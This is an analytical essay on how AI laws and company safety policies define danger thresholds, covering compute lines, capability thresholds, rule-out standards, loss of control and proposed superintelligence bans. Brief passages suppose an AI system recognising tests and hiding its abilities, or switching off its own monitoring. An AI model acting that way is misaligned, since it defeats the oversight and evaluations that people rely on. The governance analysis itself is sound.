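The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate the number of operations used to train a model. The first, which applies to many large language models, is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), then by six. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10²² operations. The second is to multiply the number of chips by how long they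 run, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach. For example, 16,000 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

To decide whether a model crosses the EU's main threshold, developers must add up the computation that contributed to its abilities, including later fine-tuning. If they generate 100 private training examples and keep the best ten, they must count the computation used to generate all 100. They may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs they use to train a smaller one.

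That last exemption can matter a lot. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁶ operations to train a parent model, 2 × 10²⁴ to generate private examples with it, and 5 × 10²⁴ to train a smaller model on those examples. The smaller model's total is 7 × 10²⁴, although it may have learned much of what the parent could do.

Developers can estimate training compute before a model exists, because they have to reserve chips months ahead. The ten specialists, by contrast, could not test their model until somebody had built it. Developers who expect to cross the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks of finding out, even if training has not ended. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends compute thresholds partly because they let officials intervene early and partly because the figure is fairly objective.

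Developers still supply the figure themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the three jurisdictions it compares has an independent technical way to verify it. The Commission also accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a model reported at 9 × 10²⁴ operations might have used 1.17 × 10²⁵. Better records could resolve this empirical uncertainty. A little vagueness also remains, because the Commission could not list every activity that contributes to a model's abilities. Developers might reasonably disagree about whether to count the computation used in a failed experiment that produced a few useful examples, though this matters only for models near the threshold.

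The bigger weakness is that training compute is an imperfect measure of danger. Models trained with more compute are usually more capable, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less. Users can also improve a model's answers by letting it work on a problem for longer, which adds nothing to its training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that every threshold it compares ignores compute used after training. A capable model also does little harm if nobody misuses it or gives it access to anything important.

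### Where the lines are

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first prominent threshold in October 2023. It required developers to report safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Earlier that month, the Biden administration had also used 10²⁶ in an export rule for unpublished model weights, but the Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) still describes 10²⁶ as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny, and several legislatures have kept it.

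| Law | Line (operations) | Status in December 2026 | Does the line catch a model at 5 × 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 | No |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | Yes, but the developer can contest it |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No |
| South Korea's Framework Act and decree | 10²⁶ | In force | No |

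The European Commission's *Article 51*, as amended to July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", which the EU's AI Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The developer of the model at 5 × 10²⁵ must therefore evaluate it, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

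The developer can try to rebut the presumption with evidence such as benchmark results. It has to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones or, in exceptional cases, that the model poses no systemic risk for some other reason. Its safeguards do not count, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. In late 2026 a developer might have a reasonable case, because the most advanced models had improved greatly since legislators chose the threshold.

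In California, the same model is at half the computing threshold, so it does not count as a frontier model however capable it is, even though it is just as dangerous there as in the EU. Part of the difference between the two thresholds may come from timing. The computing used for the largest models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and at that rate the leading developers take only about 20 months to get from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶.

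A numerical threshold can also make up for a careless definition. Wang and colleagues criticised the New York bill for defining AI as anything that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions, although its provisions on stolen model weights were clearly meant for generative models. Such a broad definition does little harm as long as a law's main duties apply only above 10²⁶ operations, because no bank's credit-scoring program comes close to that number.

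### Models on the wrong side

By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed had crossed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross it in the following months. All of these models could be risky, so the counts don't show that the threshold covers too many. Its age is better evidence that it does. OpenAI's original GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, was among the most capable models in 2023. A company that released an equally capable model in 2026, trained with the same amount of computing, would be far behind its competitors, but the EU would still presume that its model was among the most advanced.

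A compute threshold can also miss a capable model. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (six times the product of those two numbers), which is a third of the EU's threshold and roughly a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. The threshold was meant to catch models like GPT-4, but it missed DeepSeek-V3, which outperformed the original GPT-4 on many standard tests. Those results do not prove that DeepSeek-V3 was dangerous.

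Correcting these two errors would move the threshold in opposite directions. Suppose the compute used to train the largest models quadruples in a year, while better methods halve the compute needed to reach any given ability. A regulator who wants to cover only the leading models should raise a threshold of 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵. A regulator who worries about a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a virus, should lower it to 5 × 10²⁴, because the ability is just as harmful when it requires less compute. Legislators therefore have to decide whether the threshold is meant to identify the leading models or a particular ability before anyone can keep it up to date. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold, but the harms that worry its officials remain unacceptable after more advanced models appear.

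### Twenty jurisdictions without the leading developers

Most governments outside the United States and China have not adopted a compute threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals from 20 jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer. Of these documents, 59 (58%) contain provisions on general-purpose AI without defining it. Seventeen jurisdictions have at least one definition, and 15 of them rely on a written description, the kind of content a model produces, or both. Only the EU and South Korea add a capability trigger and a power to designate particular models.

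Schwab and colleagues concluded that governments define general-purpose AI most precisely in the documents where precision matters least. The 20 binding documents are the greater concern, because 15 of them lack a definition. The 58% figure is less serious than it sounds, because many of the documents are not binding and nobody can be punished for misreading them.

Even a binding rule may not need the definition, though. A 2026 resolution in Brazil applies to people who distribute synthetic election material. An official enforcing it has to know whether a video is synthetic, but not whether the model that made it was general-purpose. A missing definition is more serious when a duty falls on developers, who have to know in advance whether their model belongs to the class. The survey covers deliberately chosen jurisdictions and warns against generalising from them, so its percentages may not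 hold elsewhere.

### Changing the line or adding to it

The simplest way to fix an outdated threshold is to change it. The AI Act requires the Commission to update its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do without a new law. But Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. Frequent changes would also make planning harder for developers, who prepare training months ahead and need to know which duties will apply. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the limits, which would at least make the dates of possible changes predictable.

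The Commission can designate an individual model below the 10²⁵ threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a high-impact model. The criteria in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII* include a model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of business users. Designation would allow officials to cover a model like DeepSeek-V3 without lowering the threshold for everyone. It brings back the judgement that the threshold was meant to avoid, but causes fewer problems of fair notice because a developer's duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision. The developer can also ask for a reassessment after six months. However, designation takes time, and a developer could publish a model's weights before officials finish assessing it.

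*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a field with no consensus on compute thresholds. Some researchers support them if governments design them well, others think they are such poor proxies for risk that governments should avoid them, and a third group would use them only alongside more direct measures. The paper mentions thresholds that combine compute with test results as a possible improvement.

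Here is how such a combination could work, using invented numbers. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, ten of which could do severe harm, and a thorough test costs $1 million. Testing every model would cost $1 billion. A compute line that covers 40 models, including eight of the ten dangerous ones, would reduce that to $40 million. A lower line that covers 150 models, including all ten, would cost another $110 million. That is $55 million for each additional dangerous model, which is worth paying if each would otherwise do more than $55 million of damage. Compute only determines which models get tested, so a model can cross the line without being dangerous. The regulator would still have to decide which test results count as dangerous, as companies do when they set capability thresholds.

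Lawmakers can also regulate the company. California does this in part by requiring a developer of frontier models to publish a safety framework only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for making the company the main target, with a trigger such as its spending on AI research and development. A company's revenue and spending do not depend on how it divides computing among its models, and rules for the whole company can cover research and internal use that a rule about released models might miss. This approach also protects university laboratories and small firms from duties they cannot afford.

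But company size is another proxy. A start-up may have billions of dollars from investors but no revenue because it has nothing to sell, and a small firm could build a dangerous model by training it on a larger model's outputs. Spending would be a better measure than revenue for the start-up but would still miss the small firm. Regulating companies seems most useful for duties that require an organisation, such as keeping model weights secure or protecting employees who report problems. Regulators can use designation to cover an unusually capable model from a small developer.

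### Disputes about the number

Replacing "dangerous" with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations removes nearly all the vagueness from the trigger, but people disagree about where to set the number. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pressed for a higher EU threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The French company Mistral has an obvious interest in the threshold, since Epoch AI estimated that its Mistral Large 2 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the EU's number.

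The EU's lower threshold for training compute, which helps identify general-purpose models, rose from the 10²² operations suggested in a working paper to 10²³ in the final guidelines (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The Commission explained that the smaller models among its earlier examples came from academics and non-profit groups and were not typical of what the law was meant to cover. The threshold is only an indication, so a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if it took 10²⁴ operations to train.

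Proposals for international agreements differ much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which would prohibit training above a compute limit. One sets the limit at 10²⁴, another at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷, so the strictest limit is a thousandth of the loosest. Measuring training compute better would not narrow this range, because the people who proposed the limits disagree about how dangerous large models are and how much progress people should give up to avoid the danger.

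Like other bright-line rules, a numerical threshold lets legislators decide once which models a law covers, before any particular company's product is at stake. They can also estimate how many models each possible threshold would cover.

A numerical threshold makes it easy for companies to avoid a rule. A developer planning to use 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations could cut its training by 6% and fall just below California's threshold with almost no loss of ability. Legislators can weaken this incentive by introducing duties in stages, so that a developer gains little by staying just below any one threshold. The EU does this to some extent by imposing documentation and copyright duties on general-purpose models and safety duties on those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

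## Capability thresholds and the rule that danger must be ruled out

Training compute can help a regulator choose which models to test, but someone must still decide which test results call for action. Several AI companies do this with capability thresholds. Each threshold describes an ability in words, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the company promises stronger safeguards for any model that has it. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers agreed to set thresholds for severe risks that would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that the research organisation METR later found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies.

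### The words in the thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists four thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. Anterola and colleagues quote the cyber thresholds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025.

| Developer and danger | Wording | Words with borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" make weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | significantly, basic, serious, catastrophic |
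| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits such work | functionally, scarce |
| Anthropic, sabotage by AI | systems that are "highly relied on" and have "extensive access to sensitive assets" | highly, extensive, sensitive |
| Anthropic, automated research | models could "fully substitute" for its researchers, or AI progress doubles for reasons plausibly "substantially attributable" to automation | fully, plausibly, substantially |
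| OpenAI, cyber, "High" | automates attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | reasonably, relevant |
| OpenAI, cyber, "Critical" | finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help | many, hardened, critical |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add harm at "severe scale" | sufficient, high, severe |

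Anthropic's footnotes define some of these terms more precisely. A new weapon counts as catastrophic if it could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, and models can replace researchers at a competitive cost if they cost no more than five times as much as the researchers. But the company uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and deals separately with laws that define the term by numbers, such as California's, which refers to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.

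Some of the words are vaguer than others. An earlier Anthropic threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. "Fully" has fewer borderline cases than "significantly", but it still has some. A model might do everything a junior researcher does but need a colleague to review its plans once a week.

OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold describes the harm that results. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, for instance if it automates only attacks that criminals already carry out easily.

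### The rule-out standard

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company could keep a model under its ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This is a rule-out standard, because unless the developer can show that a model does not need the stronger safeguards, the model gets them even without proof that it has crossed a threshold.

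The required distance is a safety margin, like the one toxicologists leave below a harmful dose. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, asked for a sixfold buffer in the scale of training. The company dropped that figure in October 2024 because the science of testing could not support confident predictions about how large the buffer should be. The phrase "sufficiently far" reflects the state of the science more accurately, but it leaves both the threshold and the margin vague.

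A hypothetical example shows how this standard handles vagueness. Suppose testers score a model's ability to help novices from 0 to 100, with an error of up to 5 points either way. Everyone agrees that a model with a true ability below 50 does not help significantly and that one above 70 does, but cases in between are borderline. Under a rule-out standard, the developer must strengthen its safeguards once a model scores more than 45, because its true ability could be in the borderline range. A developer who waits for proof of significant help would not act until a model scored more than 75. If each new model scores 10 points higher than the last, that developer would act three models later.

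Perfect tests would bring the two scores to 50 and 70. A sharp threshold at 60, with the same imperfect tests, would bring them to 55 and 65. In general, a rule-out standard applies from a score of m − w/2 − e, where m is the middle of the borderline range, w is its width and e is the testing error. Missing evidence and unclear wording both make the developer act earlier, but more testing reduces only e. To reduce w, somebody has to change the wording or decide how to read it.

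Precaution that comes from w is harder to justify than precaution that comes from e, because a model does no extra harm by crossing the boundary of a vague word.

### Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's precautionary ratings

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, although it had not determined that the model needed them. The relevant threshold was the ability to "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in getting or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company added programs that monitor requests and answers and block dangerous ones. It also began limiting how fast data can leave its secure computers, which makes it harder for a thief to copy a model's weights, a very large file, unnoticed. It said it might remove or adjust these protections if it later concluded that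 the model had not crossed the threshold.

Most of the doubt about Opus 4 came from missing evidence. Anthropic reported that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tasks, which replace a direct test because nobody can ask volunteers to build a weapon. A good score on these tasks doesn't show that a beginner could do the physical work. There was also some doubt because the policy did not define how much assistance was significant.

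Anthropic also announced that it had ruled out the need for its next level of safeguards, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that the company had not publicly defined ASL-4, although it had promised in 2023 to do so before reaching ASL-3. It is fair to criticise Anthropic for breaking that promise. But the company had already described a more dangerous ability, substantially helping the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. It could judge that Opus 4 lacked this ability without first working out what safeguards the ability would require.

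OpenAI acted on similar doubts. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and other software for its user, and treated it as High risk in biology. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and chose the rating as a precaution. "Meaningfully" is as vague as "significantly", but here too the larger uncertainty was how well novices would do with the model's help.

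In February 2026 OpenAI treated a programming model as High risk in cybersecurity, again as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The wording probably mattered more here, because testers can run a model against practice networks as often as they like. They might learn exactly which networks it can break into and still disagree about whether those networks were "reasonably hardened", as the ten specialists disagreed about "dangerous". Some evidence was also missing. Anterola and colleagues describe a test in which models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, but they do not treat the results as a direct estimate of how often real crimes would succeed.

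### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical cyber level. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. It planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities.

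OpenAI went from doubt to a finding in 25 days, which suggests that in August it mainly lacked evidence. But a company can also settle a borderline case by deciding to count it. The phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems" doesn't specify a number, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI learned something new or chose a reading of "many".

Whichever explanation is right, the rule-out standard let OpenAI restrict work on Astra in August without first settling the question. If its staff had needed proof before acting, the company would have lost those weeks. The restrictions delayed some internal work, but the company could easily have lifted them if it had found that the model fell short of the threshold.

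### A trial with laboratory novices

Anthropic supported a large experiment on the question that remained open after Opus 4. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling steps in the production of a virus. Some had help from AI models and the others had only the internet. The share who completed the core sequence of tasks was 5.2% with AI help and 6.6% without it. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly four people compared with five.

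Too few people finished for the comparison to be informative. The researchers also used the results of individual tasks to estimate that AI help made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval ranges from reducing a novice's chance of success by about a quarter to making success more than two and a half times as likely.

The trial found no statistically significant help, but that does not show that the models were below Anthropic's threshold. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large, whereas the threshold uses "significant" to mean large enough to matter. Statistical significance also depends on the size of the trial, so a small trial can miss a large effect and a huge trial can detect a trivial one.

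A larger trial would narrow the interval. If its width on a ratio scale shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, as is usual, narrowing it from 0.74–2.62 to roughly 1.2–1.6 would take about 3,000 people. If the estimate were still 1.4, a novice with a 10% chance of completing a task alone would have a 14% chance with the model. People could accept this figure and still disagree about whether the help is significant, because that depends on how many people would try to make a weapon and how much harm each success would do, neither of which the trial measures.

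A threshold defined as at least doubling a novice's chance of success would avoid this. The trial of 153 people would leave open whether the model meets it, because 2 lies within that trial's interval, but the trial of 3,000 would settle the matter. Doubling might be the wrong place to draw the line, but evidence could show whether a model is above or below it.

The trial also tested models from mid-2025. Anthropic (2026) complained that developers have more powerful models by the time the results of such studies arrive. A reassuring result for an old model cannot rule out danger from a new one, so a developer following a rule-out standard would have to keep its safeguards even if the trial had shown clearly that the older models did not help.

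### When ruling out becomes difficult

These cases suggest that the vaguer a threshold is, the harder it is to rule out that a model has crossed it, so a developer following a rule-out standard takes precautions earlier. The developer can avoid this only by rewriting the threshold or changing the standard, and it has little reason to do either while the safeguards cost little. Anthropic said it had been able to adopt the Opus 4 safeguards at reasonable cost, but expected that a single company might be unable to put in place the safeguards for more capable models.

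A rule-out standard protects people from unclear wording only if the developer admits its doubts or an outsider can overrule it. The developer judges its own model, so a company that wants to avoid a precaution can use the unclear wording to declare the model "sufficiently far away" from the threshold.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the best available test. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. It conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. So the company took an extra precaution as its doubts grew,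 even though its official position was that the model had not crossed the threshold.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy, partly because of a "zone of ambiguity" in which models had clearly approached a threshold but might not have passed it. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic blamed this mostly on the immature science of testing, which is a problem of missing evidence rather than wording.

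The company wrote that its doubts had been enough to justify safeguards on its own models, but gave it a weak case for persuading others to act. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block coordinated action, as it has in climate negotiations.

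### The policy of February 2026

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company no longer promises to stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor has already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

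The burden of proof for automated research also seems to have reversed. Anthropic now considers the threshold met only if it determines that certain conditions hold, so it treats a borderline case as below the threshold. In the invented example, this is like acting at a score of 75 instead of 45. Anthropic did not make this change everywhere. It committed to keeping the Opus 4 safeguards for known weapons, and its threshold for sabotage applies as soon as it is "plausible" that AI systems could do enough damage, which is close to a rule-out standard.

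The new policy relies less on lists of required safeguards and more on whether a developer can make a "strong argument" that its systems are safe. Anthropic admitted that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. Some of the vagueness has therefore moved from the threshold to the standard of proof. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi concluded that "the central principle is trust" because the company can change the policy's contents at any time.

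The sequence fits the prediction that a developer will rewrite a threshold once it can no longer rule out having crossed it, but this is only one company, and Anthropic gave other reasons. It cited safeguards that it could not achieve alone and a political climate hostile to regulation. A sharp threshold would not have removed either problem. It might have forced a decision sooner, because the company would have known that it had crossed the threshold.

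### Revisions to the research threshold

Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research repeatedly.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for AI that can "significantly advance AI development" |
| March 2025 | It separates automating entry-level research from causing a "dramatic acceleration" in progress |
| February 2026 | It describes acceleration as fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
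| April 2026 | It explains that AI capabilities must improve twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
| July 2026 | It excludes cases where AI only prevents progress from slowing down |

The April and July changes mostly dealt with ambiguity. AI progress compounds, so "double" can mislead. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing and get three times as much out of each unit, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress means two normal years of progress happen in one, for a gain of 81 times, not 18.

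The July change concerns the baseline against which this year's progress is compared. Suppose the yearly gain would have fallen from ninefold to threefold without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, since two years of threefold gains also give a ninefold gain, but it is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this does not count, because the threshold is meant to identify when AI begins to improve itself at an accelerating pace. That is a reasonable purpose, but the revision means a model could do a great deal of research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

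The company nevertheless declared the threshold met four months later. On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned share sale, it said it had based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner pointed out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The policy allows for this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

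The declaration is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic rewrote the threshold only to avoid crossing it. It also shows that the exact number in the definition did not settle the decision by itself, because Anthropic still had to forecast the rate of progress and judge how much of it came from automation. Outsiders cannot easily repeat that judgement. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself, an objection that a better definition would not resolve.

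Other revisions changed how much a threshold covers. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version covered assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new one requires that a model be able to replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called this a clarification. The new threshold is more specific but also seems harder to meet, since a model could considerably speed up an expert team's work without replacing its best scientist.

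Anthropic set no capability threshold for cyber attacks. In its May 2025 policy, the company said that cyber attack abilities could pose serious risks but that the exact threshold was unclear. Anterola and colleagues observe that the February 2026 version dropped the category. Anthropic continued to test for these abilities, but no test result commits it to stronger safeguards.

### Scores for the frameworks

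In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues criticised the use of words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and of phrases such as "may consider" that leave a company free to do nothing. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. When a company publishes no record of its changes, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it has corrected a commitment or weakened it.

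The scores call for some caution because they rate documents rather than what companies do, involve subjective judgement, and predate Anthropic's new policy. A young industry is also likely to do badly by the standards of nuclear power. But the finding about risk tolerance is hard to dismiss, because a company can state in numbers how much risk it will accept even if it cannot yet measure the risk accurately.

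The law may discourage companies from being more precise. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Prosecutors can check a promise to act when a model doubles novices' success rate much more easily than a promise to act on "severe" risks. Legislators could remove this advantage of vague promises by setting minimum requirements for how specific a framework has to be.

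### Common thresholds based on expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose that all developers share a minimum threshold and a procedure for measuring it, though each could be stricter. For cyber attacks and biological weapons, the threshold would be an amount of expected harm. For each kind of attack, assessors would multiply the number of attacks attempted in a year by the chance that each succeeds and the average harm of a successful attack. They would do this with and without the AI model and add up the differences across all kinds of attack. They would then adjust the total for how the developer releases the model, since publishing the weights exposes people to more harm than limiting access to vetted users.

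Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 attacks each year, 2% succeed and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $200 million. With the model's help they attempt 12,000 and 3% succeed, raising the total to $360 million, so the model adds $160 million in harm. If the common threshold is $100 million, the developer cannot offer the model to the public without stronger safeguards. If vetting users would cut the added harm to $40 million, it could release the model to vetted users.

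This replaces disputes about "reasonably hardened targets" with questions that assessors can answer using evidence, though their answers may still be poor. If they put the success rate at 2.4% instead of 3%, the added harm would be $88 million and the model would pass. Anterola and colleagues describe their own inputs as illustrative. They use $500 billion a year as the total cost of cybercrime without AI, but the figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons.

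"Harm" remains vague under the proposal. The $500 billion estimate, for example, includes spending on defence but not stolen intellectual property or damaged reputations. But if all assessors counted the same losses, the remaining doubts would be mainly factual, and researchers can reduce those doubts over time.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect slow progress. Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident because they can list most of the ways a reactor fails, but a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways that nobody has listed. After a workshop with 22 experts, the researchers separated problems caused by missing data from those caused by unresolved disagreement over concepts. More data will not settle the conceptual disagreements, so regulators who adopt expected-harm thresholds would need a procedure for choosing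 between rival models of the same risk.

For automated research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on how fast AI is improving rather than on expected harm. Assessors would choose a measure of progress, establish its past trend and check whether a new model departs from it. They believe this threshold would already cover all three main companies' wording. Anthropic's revisions suggest that establishing the past trend will cause the most argument, since the result depends on what people think would have happened without AI tools.

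### Whether loss of control can have a threshold

Loss of control is an even harder case. The term roughly means that people lose the ability to direct or stop an AI system, but Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition in the AI literature. Nor did they find help in aviation, nuclear power or defence, which use the term for many different things. Writers disagree about whether it requires a system more intelligent than people. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act leaves open whether people might regain control, while the *International AI Safety Report* describes a situation with no clear way to do so.

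Much of this is ambiguity, which officials could reduce by choosing a definition. Stix and colleagues instead divide the cases by how severe a loss of control is and how hard it would be to end. Deviation, their mildest category, causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard to stop. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They warn that none of these boundaries is exact. Strict loss of control is also of little use as a trigger, because nobody could respond after it happened.

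A threshold would therefore have to identify an ability that comes before the loss of control, and there are reasons to doubt that any single ability would be enough. A system's effect depends on its tendencies, where people use it and what it can access, as well as on how capable it is. A modest system that runs a power grid unsupervised may be more worrying than a far more capable one that can only answer questions. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage reflects part of this difficulty, since it covers how much people rely on a system and what the system can access. Ruling out the ability may also become impossible if a system can recognise tests and hide what it can do, a possibility that Stelling and colleagues mention.

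Stix and colleagues set no capability thresholds. They recommend that organisations decide whether they are using a system where failure would have severe consequences, remove any tools it does not need, and give it only the permissions its work requires. These precautions also have borderline cases, because it can be unclear whether a system "needs" a tool. But a power company can stop an AI system from switching off its own monitoring without first deciding how bad the consequences must be to count as a loss of control.

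## Proposals to ban superintelligence

Some legislators and campaigners want to prevent a loss of control by banning the systems they think most likely to cause it. Most of them believe nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so a ban has to describe a technology that nobody can examine.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably, along with strong public support. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. They described superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

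This definition sets a very high bar. A system that proved theorems better than any mathematician and wrote better software than any programmer would not qualify if good negotiators, teachers and novelists were still better at their own work. Most existing systems are therefore well away from the borderline, and a petition can tolerate some vagueness because misreading it carries no criminal penalty. But designing a lethal virus doesn't require the ability to write novels, so a system might be able to do catastrophic damage long before it met the definition.

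Within a year, legislators were trying to turn the demand into law. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom.

### The wording of the American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A press release from Sanders's office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, referred instead to systems that "surpass human intelligence".

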